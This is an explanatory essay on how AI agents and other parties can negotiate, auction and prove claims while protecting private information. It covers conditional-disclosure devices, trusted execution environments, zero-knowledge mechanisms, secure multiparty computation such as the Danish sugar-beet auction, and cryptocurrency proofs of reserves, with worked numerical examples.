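In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each party hands its decisions to a device. The device takes into account which devices the others have submitted, and determines both whom it tells its owner's type and what it does in the game, such as making an offer or launching an attack. With two parties, the device at the center of their proof works like this:

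1. If the other party has submitted the agreed device, disclose the type to it and do what the agreement prescribes for the two types.
2. Otherwise, disclose nothing and take the action that holds the other party's payoff down the most.

The used robot is worth $40,000 to the seller and $60,000 to the buyer. The agreed device could trade at the midpoint of the two valuations and refuse to trade with any other device. If both sides submit it, the robot sells for $50,000 and each side gains $10,000. The devices themselves enforce this rule.

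The general result is a folk theorem, the game theorists' name for a proof that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Let x(t) be what a party of type t expects from the agreement, and let τ be the punishment that the other parties' devices carry out if it submits a different device. The agreement can be an equilibrium if, for every party and every type t,

x(t) ≥ the most that type t can expect against τ.

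The converse also holds, so no equilibrium gives any type less than it could secure against the harshest punishment. The theorem therefore covers every efficient agreement that gives each type at least that much.

In the proof, the other parties punish any party that submits a different device, and by the condition above, the deviator's best reply earns it no more than the agreement would have. The punishers must also keep their types secret, because the condition only covers a deviator that doesn't know them. A deviator that did know them could tailor its reply and might earn more than it would under the agreement. In the war example, A might submit a device that accepts B's disclosure and then attacks. B's device would not recognize it as a match and would disclose nothing, so A would still have to guess B's type. DiGiovanni and Clifton contrast this with earlier devices by Peters and Szentes,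 which disclosed types unconditionally. That left the punishing party open to exploitation, so those devices supported fewer agreements.

The theorem doesn't require agreements to be incentive compatible. Under the midpoint rule, the robot's buyer would gain if the devices took its valuation to be $44,000, because the price would fall to $42,000. A rule that relied on unsupported reports would therefore give it a reason to lie. Forges's 2013 theorem, which DiGiovanni and Clifton extend, required incentive compatibility because its devices couldn't verify types. In the newer model, the buyer can disclose only its true valuation, $60,000, or nothing.

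That last restriction is an assumption, since the model presupposes that hard evidence is available. The theorem shows how much agents could do with such evidence, but cryptography or hardware has to supply it.

The gains could be considerable even when disclosure exposes no weak point. In another example from the earlier version, two firms compete for a prize. The one that spends more wins, and both lose what they spend. Each firm's valuation of the prize is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses and each spends half the square of its valuation. A firm with a valuation of 0.8 then spends 0.32 and wins 80 percent of the time, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.32. With conditional devices, the firms could compare valuations and agree that the lower one spends nothing and the higher one spends a token amount. The same firm's expected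 gain would then be almost 0.64. But the theorem covers only the payoffs of the parties with devices. If the spending would have gone to an auctioneer, the auctioneer bears the loss, and most people would call the arrangement bid rigging.

### From devices to programs

The device in the proof cooperates only with the exact device it expects, so if two developers write different code for the same midpoint rule, their devices punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that responds to how the other program behaves. It simulates the other program, then discloses its own type and keeps to the agreement if the other program would do the same.

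Since the other program may be simulating it in turn, the simulations could go on forever. To prevent this, at each level there is a small probability ε that the program discloses and cooperates without checking. A shared random signal makes all copies do this at the same level. Programs must not be able to tell which level they are on, because they could then cooperate in simulations and cheat in the real negotiation. The unconditional cooperation can be exploited, but nobody can gain more from cheating than

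ū × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

where ū is the highest payoff in the game. With ε at 1 percent, this is about 2 percent of ū.

A party still has to show, through attestation, that the code it shares is the code that decides. It also has to keep that code from revealing the party's private information before the other side has disclosed anything. One of DiGiovanni and Clifton's suggestions is for agents to place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's code and report only what the devices agree to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents.

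*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their strategies or source code, and that different implementations may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton had already conceded that neither the institutions nor the AI systems of the time were transparent enough, and that independently trained agents might not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

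They also mention the problem of choosing among several efficient agreements, which better engineering won't remove. A device that sells the robot for $41,000 can be an equilibrium, and so can one that sells it for $59,000, so the agents would still have to bargain over which device to use.

### Showing an idea before selling it

Ideas are hard to sell because buyers can't judge an idea without seeing it, and have little reason to pay once they've seen it. This is the economist Kenneth Arrow's disclosure paradox. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes to solve it with AI agents running in a TEE.

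In the model, an inventor has an idea that would be worth ω with an investor's backing. Only the inventor knows ω, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without the investor, the inventor can realize only a fraction a of that value. The investor can take whatever part of the idea it sees and pay nothing, a form of what economists call hold-up. The inventor therefore shows nothing and gets aω, while the investor gets 0. If ω = 0.8 and a = 0.5, the inventor gets 0.4, and the other half of the value is lost.

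The TEE changes the sequence of events:

1. Both sides choose whether to send an agent into the TEE. If either declines, they are back in the situation above.
2. The investor gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives its agent the idea.
3. Inside the TEE, the inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent, and they bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the TEE releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either walks out, or an agreed time runs out, it deletes the session.

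The paper assumes that the agents split the gain from trade equally, so that each side gets what it would have had without a deal plus half of the gain. The inventor's payoff is then

aω + ½(ω − aω) = ((1 + a)/2) × ω.

In the example, the inventor's share is three quarters, so the price is 0.6 and the investor keeps 0.2. Both do better than without the TEE. The inventor also has no reason to hold anything back. If it showed only a part worth 0.6, it would receive 0.45 and could earn 0.1 from the rest on its own, a total of 0.55. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium, as long as the idea is not so valuable that breaking into the hardware would be profitable.

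The investor can also use the budget as a strategic commitment. If it gives its agent only 0.5, an inventor who could make 0.4 alone might accept that amount, and the investor would get 0.3 instead of 0.2. But it would lose any inventor who could make more than 0.5 alone. Stephenson and colleagues add that an inventor could respond by selling only part of the idea. A part worth about 0.67 would have a price of 0.5. The inventor would then end up with about 0.57 in total and the investor with about 0.17, less than the 0.2 it would have had without limiting the budget.

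The budget's main purpose is to limit the damage from mistakes. Suppose the investor's agent tries to offer θω, where θ = (1 + a)/2 is the inventor's share, but makes a random error of up to m in either direction. The inventor's agent refuses if the offer is too low, and the budget limits how much the investor can overpay if it is too high. If the budget is θ, the right price for the best possible idea, and θ is 0.6, the investor still gains on average for any m below 0.6. Without a cap, m would have to be below 0.4.

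The cap helps less when the inventor has a better alternative. With a = 0.5, the same calculation gives limits of about 0.29 with the cap and 0.25 without it. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the arrangement preserves most of the gains from trade even with quite flawed agents, but in this version of their model it preserves only half, because any underpayment ends the deal. An inventor's agent that tolerated slightly low offers would avoid much of this loss. The model also assumes that the agents act on the TEE's protection, but Bottazzi and Park (2026) found in *Security awareness in LLM agents* that a successful attestation made some language models disclose more and others less.

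### What an agent gains by forgetting

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, study forgetting more generally. Game theorists describe a player's knowledge by grouping the histories of play that it can't tell apart. They usually assume perfect recall, meaning a player never loses a distinction it could once make. Schlegel and Sun imagine a pill, X, that a player can take once while the others watch. Taking X merges some of the player's groups for the rest of the game without changing anyone's payoffs.

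With X, a buyer of information can put money in escrow and inspect the information. If it decides not to buy, it gets the money back only after taking the pill. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) also mentions Arrow's paradox as a reason to design AI agents that forget. The pill could also help the two countries on the verge of war. Each could send a general to inspect the other's bases and negotiate, and neither general would remember anything useful for an attack.

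An agent can also gain from forgetting when nobody else does. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, a shop sells the same customer one item today and another tomorrow. The customer values each item at the same amount, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers today's purchase, it can raise the price tomorrow, so the customer is reluctant to buy today. In equilibrium, the shop charges 0.3 today. Customers who value each item at 0.6 or more buy today, then pay 0.6 tomorrow. The others wait, and tomorrow's price for them is still 0.3. The shop's average revenue is 0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45. If it can credibly forget the customer, it charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5.

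The shop gains 0.05, but the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25. The total gain from trade is therefore slightly lower when the shop forgets.

In another of their examples, a carpet seller asks $10,000 and a buyer offers $4,000, though either might settle for less than it demands. Normally each holds out for a while, hoping the other will take it for the stubborn type. A buyer who takes X no longer knows how long the haggling has gone on, so the seller can't wear it down by waiting and gives in. They reach a deal sooner, at the buyer's price. Schlegel and Sun construct this equilibrium for the case in which only the buyer has the pill. Forgetting serves here as a strategic commitment, which the seller also has good reason to want.

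For AI agents, the pill would be a TEE that deletes what a language model has read. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) had already simulated such a market without the hardware. Its buyer agents had to answer questions by buying passages from 725 research papers. They could read a passage before deciding whether to pay, and forgot whatever they didn't buy. They produced better answers than agents that had to choose by titles and other metadata.

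Forgetting is harder when an agent keeps notes. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a secret, let the memory system write a summary, and then deleted the original record. With a single question, they could still get the secret from a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in about two thirds of cases, but never from matched agents that hadn't seen it. In a separate test, only the secret's parts and a rule for combining them survived, and three models put it back together in 62 to 99 percent of cases. When the researchers also removed or rebuilt every summary based on the deleted record, they recovered nothing, but this relied on a complete log of where each summary came from.

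An NDAI session avoids most of this by deleting everything at once, but the investor still learns the outcome. An investor could tell its agent to leave immediately if the invention uses a certain compound and otherwise to let the time run out, and so learn one fact from each failed session. Much less information would leak if sessions had a fixed length and each investor could hold only one.

### Checking what goes into the box

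These schemes protect information from misuse after an agent discloses it. For the disclosure to count as evidence, the other agent must also be able to tell whether it is true.

The NDAI model is most convincing here because the evidence is the thing for sale. An inventor can hold back part of an idea but can't show more than it has, so it can demonstrate any value up to ω. Proofs of a lower limit that satisfy normality have the same structure. If the idea is software or a mathematical proof, the investor's agent can run or check it on the spot.

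Other ideas are harder to check from inside a computer. Stephenson and colleagues begin with John Harrison, the English clockmaker who spent decades trying to collect a reward for a clock that let sailors find their longitude. They suggest that his agent could have shown the clock's properties to the king's agent inside a TEE. But a design doesn't prove that a clock keeps time on a rolling ship, so the king's agent would also have needed the log of a sea trial and a reason to trust whoever kept it.

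Valuations are harder still, and the NDAI model mostly avoids them. It assumes that the idea is worth the same ω to the investor as to the partnership, and that both sides know a, the fraction of ω the inventor could realize alone. If only the inventor knew a, the inventor of an idea worth 0.8 could raise the price from 0.6 to 0.76 by claiming that a is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. Deleting the transcript afterwards would not make that claim more credible.

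DiGiovanni and Clifton's secure box works best if the agent is bargaining for itself, because its private information is then somewhere in the code the other copy reads. An agent that negotiates for a firm has only the information the firm gives it. The firm that values the robot at $60,000 could tell its agent that the value is $44,000. The agent would then pass inspection, match the seller's device, disclose the only figure it has, and buy the robot for $42,000.

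## The case for reaching a deal with nothing disclosed

Conditional disclosure still requires one agent to hand its information to another program. Supporters of a second approach would have the two sides compute the deal without revealing either valuation. People tried something similar with paper and sealing wax long before computers.

### Goethe's sealed note

In January 1797, Johann Wolfgang von Goethe offered his epic poem *Hermann and Dorothea* to the publisher Vieweg with a secret reserve price. Karl August Böttiger held the price in a sealed note and was to open it, and sell at that price, only if Vieweg offered more. Otherwise Goethe would take the note back unopened and end the negotiation. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski call Böttiger Goethe's lawyer, but the German article *Märkte vom Reißbrett* says he was an Oberkonsistorialrat, a senior church administrator.

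Moldovanu and Tietzel (1998) explain in *Goethe's Second-Price Auction* what Goethe stood to gain. Vieweg's offer determined whether he got the poem but not what he paid, so his best offer was what the poem was worth to him. Goethe would then learn that figure, which publishers normally kept from authors. Goethe could have earned just as much by naming his price openly, but Vieweg would have answered only yes or no. The sealed note also kept Goethe's demand secret if there was no sale, which could have helped him sell similar works later.

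Böttiger spoiled the plan by writing to Vieweg that he could not bid under 200 Friedrichs d'or, or 1,000 talers. This was the sum in the note, and Vieweg offered exactly that. The leak didn't cost Goethe any money, because he would have received 1,000 talers for a higher offer too. But he never learned what the poem was worth to Vieweg, who by Tietzel's estimate made 2,600 talers on the first edition alone.

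Böttiger was supposed to keep Goethe's price secret from Vieweg, and because he held the note, Goethe couldn't change the price after seeing Vieweg's offer. If Goethe had kept the note himself, he could have read an offer of 1,500 talers and written a new note asking for 1,499. A cryptographic commitment can hide the price and prevent Goethe from changing it without relying on Böttiger.

### Hidden rules and public proofs

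*Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023), an earlier version of *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, extends this idea from a price to any mechanism, meaning any set of rules that turns the parties' reports into an outcome. The designer of a mechanism normally publishes it so that others can check it, but this may reveal a trade secret. Suppose a seller has a cost of 40 and thinks that buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Its most profitable price is (100 + 40)/2 = 70. A buyer who knows the seller's belief can calculate the cost from the price, as 2 × 70 − 100 = 40.

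Their protocol lets the seller keep the mechanism secret:

1. The seller sends a commitment to the mechanism, with a zero-knowledge proof that the mechanism is incentive compatible and individually rational. The second property means that nobody who reports honestly can expect to lose by taking part.
2. The buyer reports its valuation.
3. The seller announces the outcome, with a zero-knowledge proof that it follows from the sealed mechanism.

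The simplest mechanism is a single hidden price. Suppose prices run from 0 to 7 in units of $10,000, and the seller chooses a price of 6, writes it in binary as 110, and seals each digit separately. If the buyer reports a valuation of 7, the seller opens the seals and the buyer pays 6. If the buyer reports 4, there is no sale, and the seller has to prove that its price is at least 5 without revealing it.

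The proof works digit by digit, like the proof that the manufacturer's cost is at least 3. In general, if s₁s₂s₃ are the digits of the price and b₁b₂b₃ those of the bound, the price is at least as high as the bound exactly when, for every position i with bᵢ = 1,

sᵢ = 1, or sⱼ = 1 for some earlier position j with bⱼ = 0.

The bound 5 is 101 in binary, so the seller proves that s₁ = 1 and that at least one of s₂ and s₃ is 1. Prices of 5, 6 and 7 would all pass, so the buyer learns only what the refusal to sell already implied.

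With two goods, one price can stay hidden even after a sale. Suppose a buyer needs only one robot, values model A at 70 and model B at 60, and gets A for 50. The buyer learns only that B's price is at least 40, because B would have been the better purchase at any lower price.

A single price needs no proof of incentive compatibility, since the buyer can't change it by misreporting, but more complicated mechanisms do. In another of Canetti and colleagues' examples, the seller sets one price for a half chance of getting the good and a second price for the other half chance. Suppose these prices are 30 and 20. The rule gives a buyer nothing if half its valuation is below the first price, so a buyer with a valuation of 55 gets nothing if it is honest but gets the good for 50 if it reports 60. Honest reporting is best for every buyer exactly when the first price is no higher than the second. The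 seller can prove that its two sealed prices meet this condition without revealing either.

The general protocol has to meet four requirements, which depend on B, the computing power of a cheater, and ε, the largest acceptable chance that the cheater succeeds.

- Implementing: if the designer follows the instructions, all checks pass and the outcome is the one its mechanism prescribes.
- Committing: whatever a designer with computing power up to B does, there is some incentive-compatible and individually rational mechanism M, fixed before it sees the reports t, such that the chance of its announcing an outcome that passes the checks but differs from M(t) is at most ε.
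- Hiding: take any two mechanisms that have the proved properties and give the same outcome for the actual reports. A participant with computing power up to B can't tell which of them the designer sealed. Formally, the probability that it guesses "the first" differs by at most ε between the two cases.
- Computationally unobtrusive: honest parties need only modestly more computing power than if the designer had published the mechanism. As B or 1/ε grows, their work grows more slowly than any positive power of either.

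Canetti and colleagues prove that protocols with all four properties exist for every mechanism a computer can run, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to solve.

Bargaining is one suggested application. An offer normally reveals something about the party that makes it, and hiding the offer avoids this. Čopič and Ponsatí found that buyers and sellers may do better if a mediator keeps their offers hidden. Hörner and Vieille found that agreement is more likely in some markets with uncertain quality if offers stay hidden until someone accepts. The protocol could replace the mediator in both cases. A party could also seal its whole bargaining strategy at the start, prove some property of it, and later prove that each move follows from it.

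The method is less useful to a buyer who has to choose between suppliers. A supplier that charges 7 can prove that its mechanism is incentive compatible and individually rational just as easily as one that charges 3, so the proofs don't help the buyer decide which to approach. Canetti and colleagues leave this problem aside, but note that the buyer could use cryptography to compare the sealed mechanisms and learn only which one it prefers.

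### Auctioneers who cheat unseen

With several buyers, a seller has more ways to cheat. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If two firms bid 60 and 45 for a robot, the winner should pay 45. But if the firms send their bids privately, the auctioneer can tell the winner that the other bid was 59, and the winner has no way to check.

In *Credible Auctions* (2020), Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't profit by breaking the rules in ways bidders wouldn't notice. They prove that an auction that maximizes the seller's revenue can have at most two of three properties: it collects all bids in a single round, it makes honest bidding the best choice whatever others do, and it is credible. A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays its own bid, but this gives bidders a reason to bid less than their valuations.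 An auction with a rising price encourages honest bidding but takes many rounds. It is credible because an auctioneer who pushes the price up with false claims of competition risks losing the last real bidder.

Cryptographic commitments relax the trilemma. A seller can cheat in a second-price auction by inventing a reserve price after seeing the bids. Canetti and colleagues prevent this by having the seller seal the reserve first. If the reserve is above every bid, the seller proves this and keeps the item. If it lies between the two highest bids, the seller opens it and the winner pays that amount. If it is no higher than the second-highest bid, the seller proves this without opening it and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Canetti and colleagues mention a claim in an antitrust lawsuit that Google had tweaked reserve prices in its auctions, and suggest that a firm could use such proofs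 to show regulators that it follows the rules without revealing its trade secrets.

A sealed reserve doesn't prevent fake bids. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) address these with a two-round auction. Everyone first seals a bid and pays a deposit, and the auctioneer passes all the sealed bids on to the bidders. Then everyone opens their bids. The auctioneer can still enter a fake bid of 59, but only before it knows the real ones. If the highest real bid is 55, the fake bid wins and the robot stays unsold. A single fake bid therefore works like a reserve price, which the auctioneer could have set openly.

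The auctioneer would do better to seal fake bids of 50, 53, 56 and 59 and open only those below the highest real bid. This is expensive because anyone who leaves a bid unopened forfeits the deposit. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that large enough deposits make the auction credible if very high valuations are sufficiently rare. Their construction fails for some distributions in which very high valuations are more common. It also relies on opening the bids to protect bidders from the auctioneer, so it does little for a firm that wants to keep its valuation private.

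### Replacing the mediator

In the hidden-price protocol, too, the buyer reveals its valuation. A buyer who reports 4 when the price is 6 goes home without a robot, and the seller now knows what to charge it next time. A mediator could protect both sides by collecting the two reservation prices and announcing only whether there is a deal and at what price. Secure multiparty computation can take the mediator's place. The agents first agree on a function of the seller's figure c and the buyer's figure v, such as

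f(c, v) = (c + v)/2 if v ≥ c, and "no deal" otherwise.

Both then learn the value of f and nothing else. If there is no deal, they don't find out how far apart they were.

The 2023 version of Canetti and colleagues' paper includes a small protocol of this kind for when the seller's figure is itself the price. For each possible price, the seller seals a 1 if it is the actual price and a 0 if not, and proves that it sealed at most one 1. The buyer then seals a 1 for each price it would pay and a 0 for the others.

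Here is how the buyer and seller find a match, using the same small numbers as before. All arithmetic is modulo 23, and a seal on a 1 is a power of 3. At its actual price of 6, the seller uses the exponent 4, so its seal is 3⁴ = 12. The buyer is willing to pay 6 and uses the exponent 5, so its seal is 3⁵ = 13. The buyer also raises the seller's seal to the power 5 and sends the result, 12⁵ = 18. The seller raises the buyer's seal to the power 4 and gets 13⁴ = 18. The results match because both are 3²⁰, so there is a deal at 6. At a price it wouldn't pay, the buyer sends a random number instead, which practically never matches when the primes are realistically large.

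The seller can run this test only at its actual price, because that is the only seal for which it knows an exponent of 3. So the seller learns whether the buyer would pay 6 and nothing else about the buyer's valuation. The buyer learns the price only if there is a deal.

Canetti and colleagues warn that secure multiparty computation often requires far more computing power than zero-knowledge proofs. It also gives the parties new opportunities for threats, because each has to keep sending messages until the result is known.

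### The sugar-beet auction

In January 2008, Danish farmers used such a computation to trade contracts for delivering sugar beets to Danisco, the only processor on the Danish market. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues write in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* that, to their knowledge, this was the first large practical application of the technology. After the European Union cut its support for beet production, many contracts needed to move to farms where growing beets was still profitable, but there was no national market for them.

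The farmers didn't want Danisco to run an auction, because it could use their bids when it next negotiated prices with them. But Danisco had to be involved because it administered the contracts, some of which secured farmers' debts to it. A consulting firm would have been expensive, and everyone would still have had to agree on how it should protect the data. So they used three computers as the auctioneer, run by Danisco, the growers' association and the research project that built the system.

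Each farmer stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. The software split every quantity into three shares, one for each computer. To share a quantity of 6, it could pick a random number such as 5 and send out 6 + 5, 6 + 10 and 6 + 15, which are 11, 16 and 21. One share alone reveals nothing, because the arithmetic is again modulo a prime and any quantity could have produced that share. Any two shares reveal the quantity. With the first two, the calculation is 2 × 11 − 16 = 6.

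The computers could add up demand without seeing any bid. Modulo 23, a second farmer's quantity of 4 might have the shares 13, 22 and 8. Each computer adds its two shares, which gives 1, 15 and 6. The first two sums reveal the total, 2 × 1 − 15 = −13, which is 10 modulo 23. The real system kept the totals hidden too, using another protocol to check whether demand exceeded supply at the middle price. It then repeated this check in the upper or lower half of the price list. About 12 comparisons were enough to find the price at which supply and demand came closest.

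The 1,229 farmers who took part submitted bids containing about nine million numbers. According to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, the computation took about thirty minutes. Farmers traded rights to produce about 25,000 tons of beets. Nearly 80 percent of the farmers surveyed agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential.

The auction's security depended on who ran the computers. Bogetoft and colleagues assumed that all three operators would follow the protocol, and any two of them could have pooled their shares and read every bid. This was a reasonable risk for Danisco and the growers' association, whose interests conflict, but a negotiation between two firms has no obvious third operator. Two-party protocols don't need one, but they require more computation.

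Bogetoft and colleagues also explain why they didn't put the bids into secure hardware. Even if nobody can break into the hardware, it holds all the data in readable form, and someone has to install, update and back it up. Even with the remote attestation that TEEs offer, the parties would still have to trust the chip.

The organizers ran the auction again, and Talviste's survey of practical uses of the technology reports that it continued in later years and that an analysis of financial data in Estonia followed. *Efficient and Confidential Reallocation of Contracts* (Bogetoft and Nielsen, 2010) lists negotiation among the other possible uses. The beet auction shows that the computation was practical even on 2008 laptops. It is weaker evidence about bargaining between two parties, because one farmer among 1,229 could hardly move the price, while under the midpoint rule each party's figure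 has half the weight in setting it.

### What the outcome gives away

Even a perfectly secure computation reveals its result. If the price is halfway between the two reports, each side can work out the other's report from the price and its own, so when there is a deal, the midpoint rule hides the reports only from outsiders. If the firms trade again next month, the seller can start negotiating from the buyer's valuation.

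The agents can reduce the leak by choosing a less informative rule. Suppose both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the agents fix a price of 50 in advance. The protocol reports a deal if the buyer's valuation is at least 50 and the seller's is at most 50. Each agent then learns only which side of 50 the other's valuation is on. But a buyer with a valuation of 45 and a seller with a valuation of 20 no longer trade. The fixed price captures three quarters of the possible gains, compared with 84 percent for the best procedure in Myerson and Satterthwaite's analysis.

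Another option is to randomize the payment. In Canetti and colleagues' version, a buyer who accepts a hidden price of 6 pays 8 with probability 6/8 and otherwise pays nothing, so it pays 6 on average. To make the draw fair, the seller first seals a random number, say 5 (101 in binary), and the buyer replies with its own, say 3 (011). Flipping each digit of the seller's number where the buyer's has a 1 gives 110, or 6. The buyer pays if this sealed result is below the hidden price. Here both are 6, so the buyer gets the machine for free, and the seller proves that the comparison came out this way.

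The buyer can't compute the price from a single payment, but it does learn something, because it is twice as likely to have to pay if the hidden price is 6 as if it is 3. If it buys a hundred times at the same price and has to pay 75 times, it can estimate the price quite well. A single expensive purchase reveals less, but the buyer takes a bigger gamble. A buyer that values the machine at $70,000 may have to pay $80,000 for it, which a firm with a fixed budget may be unable to do.

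Outcomes can also reveal hidden rules. Canetti and colleagues consider a designer who secretly gives some parties' interests more weight than others'. To encourage honest reports, the designer pays each party based on the others' reported gains, scaled by the ratio of the weights. If the second of two parties reported a gain of 30 and the first receives 60, anyone who sees both figures can tell that the second party counts twice as much. Canetti and colleagues prove that a single outcome reveals all the weights to someone who knows everyone's reports, unless every party reported a value of zero for every outcome. A designer may therefore want to hide the parties' reports to keep the weights secret.

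Running a protocol repeatedly can reveal more than running it once. Suppose two agents use a protocol that reveals only whether the buyer's figure covers the seller's cost. If the buyer's agent can run it again with new figures, it can search for the cost the way the beet auction searched for its price, and 12 answers are enough to pick out one of 4,000 possible costs. Even if a "yes" is binding, the agent can start with a low figure and raise it slightly each time until it gets a deal at almost exactly the seller's cost. The seller can prevent this by requiring the buyer to seal one figure and use it in every run, but only if the buyer can't come back under another name.

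## The case that a proof is only as good as the record beneath it: budgets, reserves and bank data

Conditional disclosure and secret computation both start from figures that the parties supply, which may be false. An issuer's signature on the figures would help, but sceptics reply that trusting them then means trusting the issuer and the process that produced its record.

Blockchain developers call this the oracle problem. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that makes payments automatically, for example to a traveller whose flight is late. The program has no access to airport records, so it depends on an oracle, a service that supplies facts from outside, and it will pay out even if the oracle's report is false. Some of the clearest statements of the problem come from people who build oracles. TLSNotary is open-source software for proving what a website sent, and its *Frequently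 Asked Questions* states that it does not solve the oracle problem. Anyone who relies on its proofs has to trust the website and, unless they witnessed the data themselves, whoever did. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) proves the security of a similar system, but the proof assumes an honest server, so whatever the server sends counts as the truth.

### A genuine invoice for a staged sale

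Suppose a machine costs its manufacturer $22,000 to build, and the manufacturer's agent wants to convince a buyer that the cost is at least $30,000. The manufacturer's owner also owns a company that makes motors. That company sells the manufacturer a $2,000 motor for $12,000, signs the invoice and receives the money by bank transfer. A month later it pays $10,000 back as a "consulting fee". The invoices for the machine total $32,000, and the agent can give the buyer a zero-knowledge proof that they come to at least $30,000.

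The supplier really signed the invoice, the bank's record of the payment is accurate, and the proof is sound. But manufacturers with low costs and obliging suppliers can also present such a proof, and better cryptography would not exclude them, because their invoices are genuine. To identify them, the buyer would need to know who owns the supplier and where the money went next. Zero knowledge makes this harder because it hides the supplier's name unless the buyer thinks to ask about it.

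A record can also be false by accident. In February 2026 the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb meant to give customers in a promotion small sums in won but credited them with bitcoins instead. The credits came to about 620,000 bitcoins, according to fnnews (2026), although Bithumb held only 40,000 to 50,000. The Investor's *Mistaken credits briefly sent bitcoin prices plunging* calls them "ghost bitcoins" on the exchange's internal ledger. Until Bithumb corrected the ledger, a customer could have given a valid proof of a balance that had been credited by mistake.

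### What an exchange holds and what it owes

Proofs about money are most common at cryptocurrency exchanges. An exchange keeps its customers' coins much as a bank keeps deposits, and the customers want to know that the coins are still there. To show that it is solvent, the exchange has to prove that it holds at least a certain amount and owes no more than that.

An exchange's holdings are the easier half to prove. Anyone can look up how many bitcoins each address on the blockchain contains, and only someone with the address's private key can spend them. The exchange can show that it has the key by signing a fresh message with it or by moving an agreed sum. According to *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015), the exchange Mt. Gox reassured customers in 2011 by moving more than 420,000 bitcoins in a single transaction. It later collapsed after losing over $450 million of its customers'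 assets.

For debts, the exchange could publish every customer's balance, but few customers would want that. Greg Maxwell proposed a more discreet method in 2013, now known as a Merkle sum tree. With four customers who have 5, 3, 8 and 4 coins, it works like this:

1. For each customer, the exchange hashes the balance together with the customer's ID and a random number, and records the balance next to the hash.
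2. It joins the entries in pairs. The balances add up to 5 + 3 = 8 and 8 + 4 = 12, and it hashes each sum together with the two hashes below it.
3. It joins these two entries in the same way, which gives 8 + 12 = 20, and publishes the result.
4. The customer with 3 coins receives their random number, the neighbouring entry of 5 and the other pair's entry of 12. They recompute the sums and hashes and check that they arrive at the published entry.

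Now suppose the exchange has only 16 coins left. If it sets the last customer's balance to zero, the total falls to 16 and the exchange looks solvent. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (2026) describes this attack, and *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) notes that the proof remains mathematically valid when an exchange leaves accounts out. Only the customers it leaves out can notice, but the exchange doesn't know who will check. If 5 percent of customers check at random and the exchange falsifies 100 accounts, its chance of going undetected is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. It could improve its odds by picking accounts that nobody has logged into for years.

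Maxwell's tree also reveals the exchange's total debts and lets the customer with 3 coins see that someone else has exactly 5. Provisions hides both facts by sealing balances in commitments, which let the exchange add the balances without unsealing them. In the earlier arithmetic modulo 23, the seal on a balance v with a random exponent r is 2ᵛ × 3ʳ. A balance of 3 with the exponent 5 gives 12, and a balance of 4 with the exponent 2 gives 6. Multiplying the seals gives 12 × 6 = 3 (mod 23), which is 2⁷ × 3⁷, a seal on the total of 7.

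- **Debts.** The exchange seals every balance and lets each customer check their own. It also proves that no balance is negative, since it could otherwise invent a customer with −4 coins. The product of the seals is a seal on its total debts.
- **Holdings.** It takes a large set of Bitcoin addresses, most of which belong to other people. For each address it seals either the balance or zero, and it proves that it knows the private key wherever it counted a balance. The product is a seal on its total holdings, and outsiders can't tell which addresses are its own.
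- **Solvency.** It divides the second seal by the first. If its holdings are also 7, sealed with the exponent 1, their seal is 2⁷ × 3 = 16, and 16/3 = 13 (mod 23). The powers of 2 have cancelled, which leaves 13 = 3⁵. The exchange proves that it knows the exponent 5, just as the manufacturer proved that it knew the exponent behind a sealed digit. With a minor change, it can prove that its holdings exceed its debts.

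Dagher and colleagues estimated that one computer could do all this in a few hours for an exchange with millions of customers, and that the proof would take up less than 20 gigabytes.

### Borrowed coins and old snapshots

An exchange can prove that it has the keys to some coins without owning them. A friend with a large holding could lend it coins for the day of the proof, or let it use the friend's keys. Gathering all the coins at a single address wouldn't rule this out, because the friend and the exchange could split the key so that neither can spend the coins alone. Dagher and colleagues consider the problem fundamental, because no system can prove cryptographically that an exchange intends to give its customers their money back.

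These proofs can catch two exchanges that count the same coins if each exchange publishes an extra value computed from each of its private keys, because the same key produces the same value in both proofs. But the exchanges have to run their proofs at the same time, and a friend who lends coins but isn't an exchange publishes nothing to compare. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023) gives such loans as one reason why a list of wallets does not prove solvency, even if the exchange controls the keys. Like the overpriced motor, coins borrowed for an afternoon leave a genuine record of something arranged for the occasion.

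Proofs of reserves have nevertheless gone from rare to expected across the industry, according to The Block's *Proof of Reserves* (2026). Leading exchanges use Merkle trees, and some add zero-knowledge proofs. In 2025 the security firm OtterSec built a zero-knowledge system with the exchange Backpack, based on the one used at OKX, a larger exchange, according to OtterSec's *PoRv2* (2025). In June 2026, Bybit (2026) published its 36th report. Customers had about 5.55 billion USDT, a token worth roughly a dollar, and the exchange's wallets held 5.89 billion, or 106 percent of that. Another firm, Hacken, verified the report, but the balances were 13 days old when the report was published.

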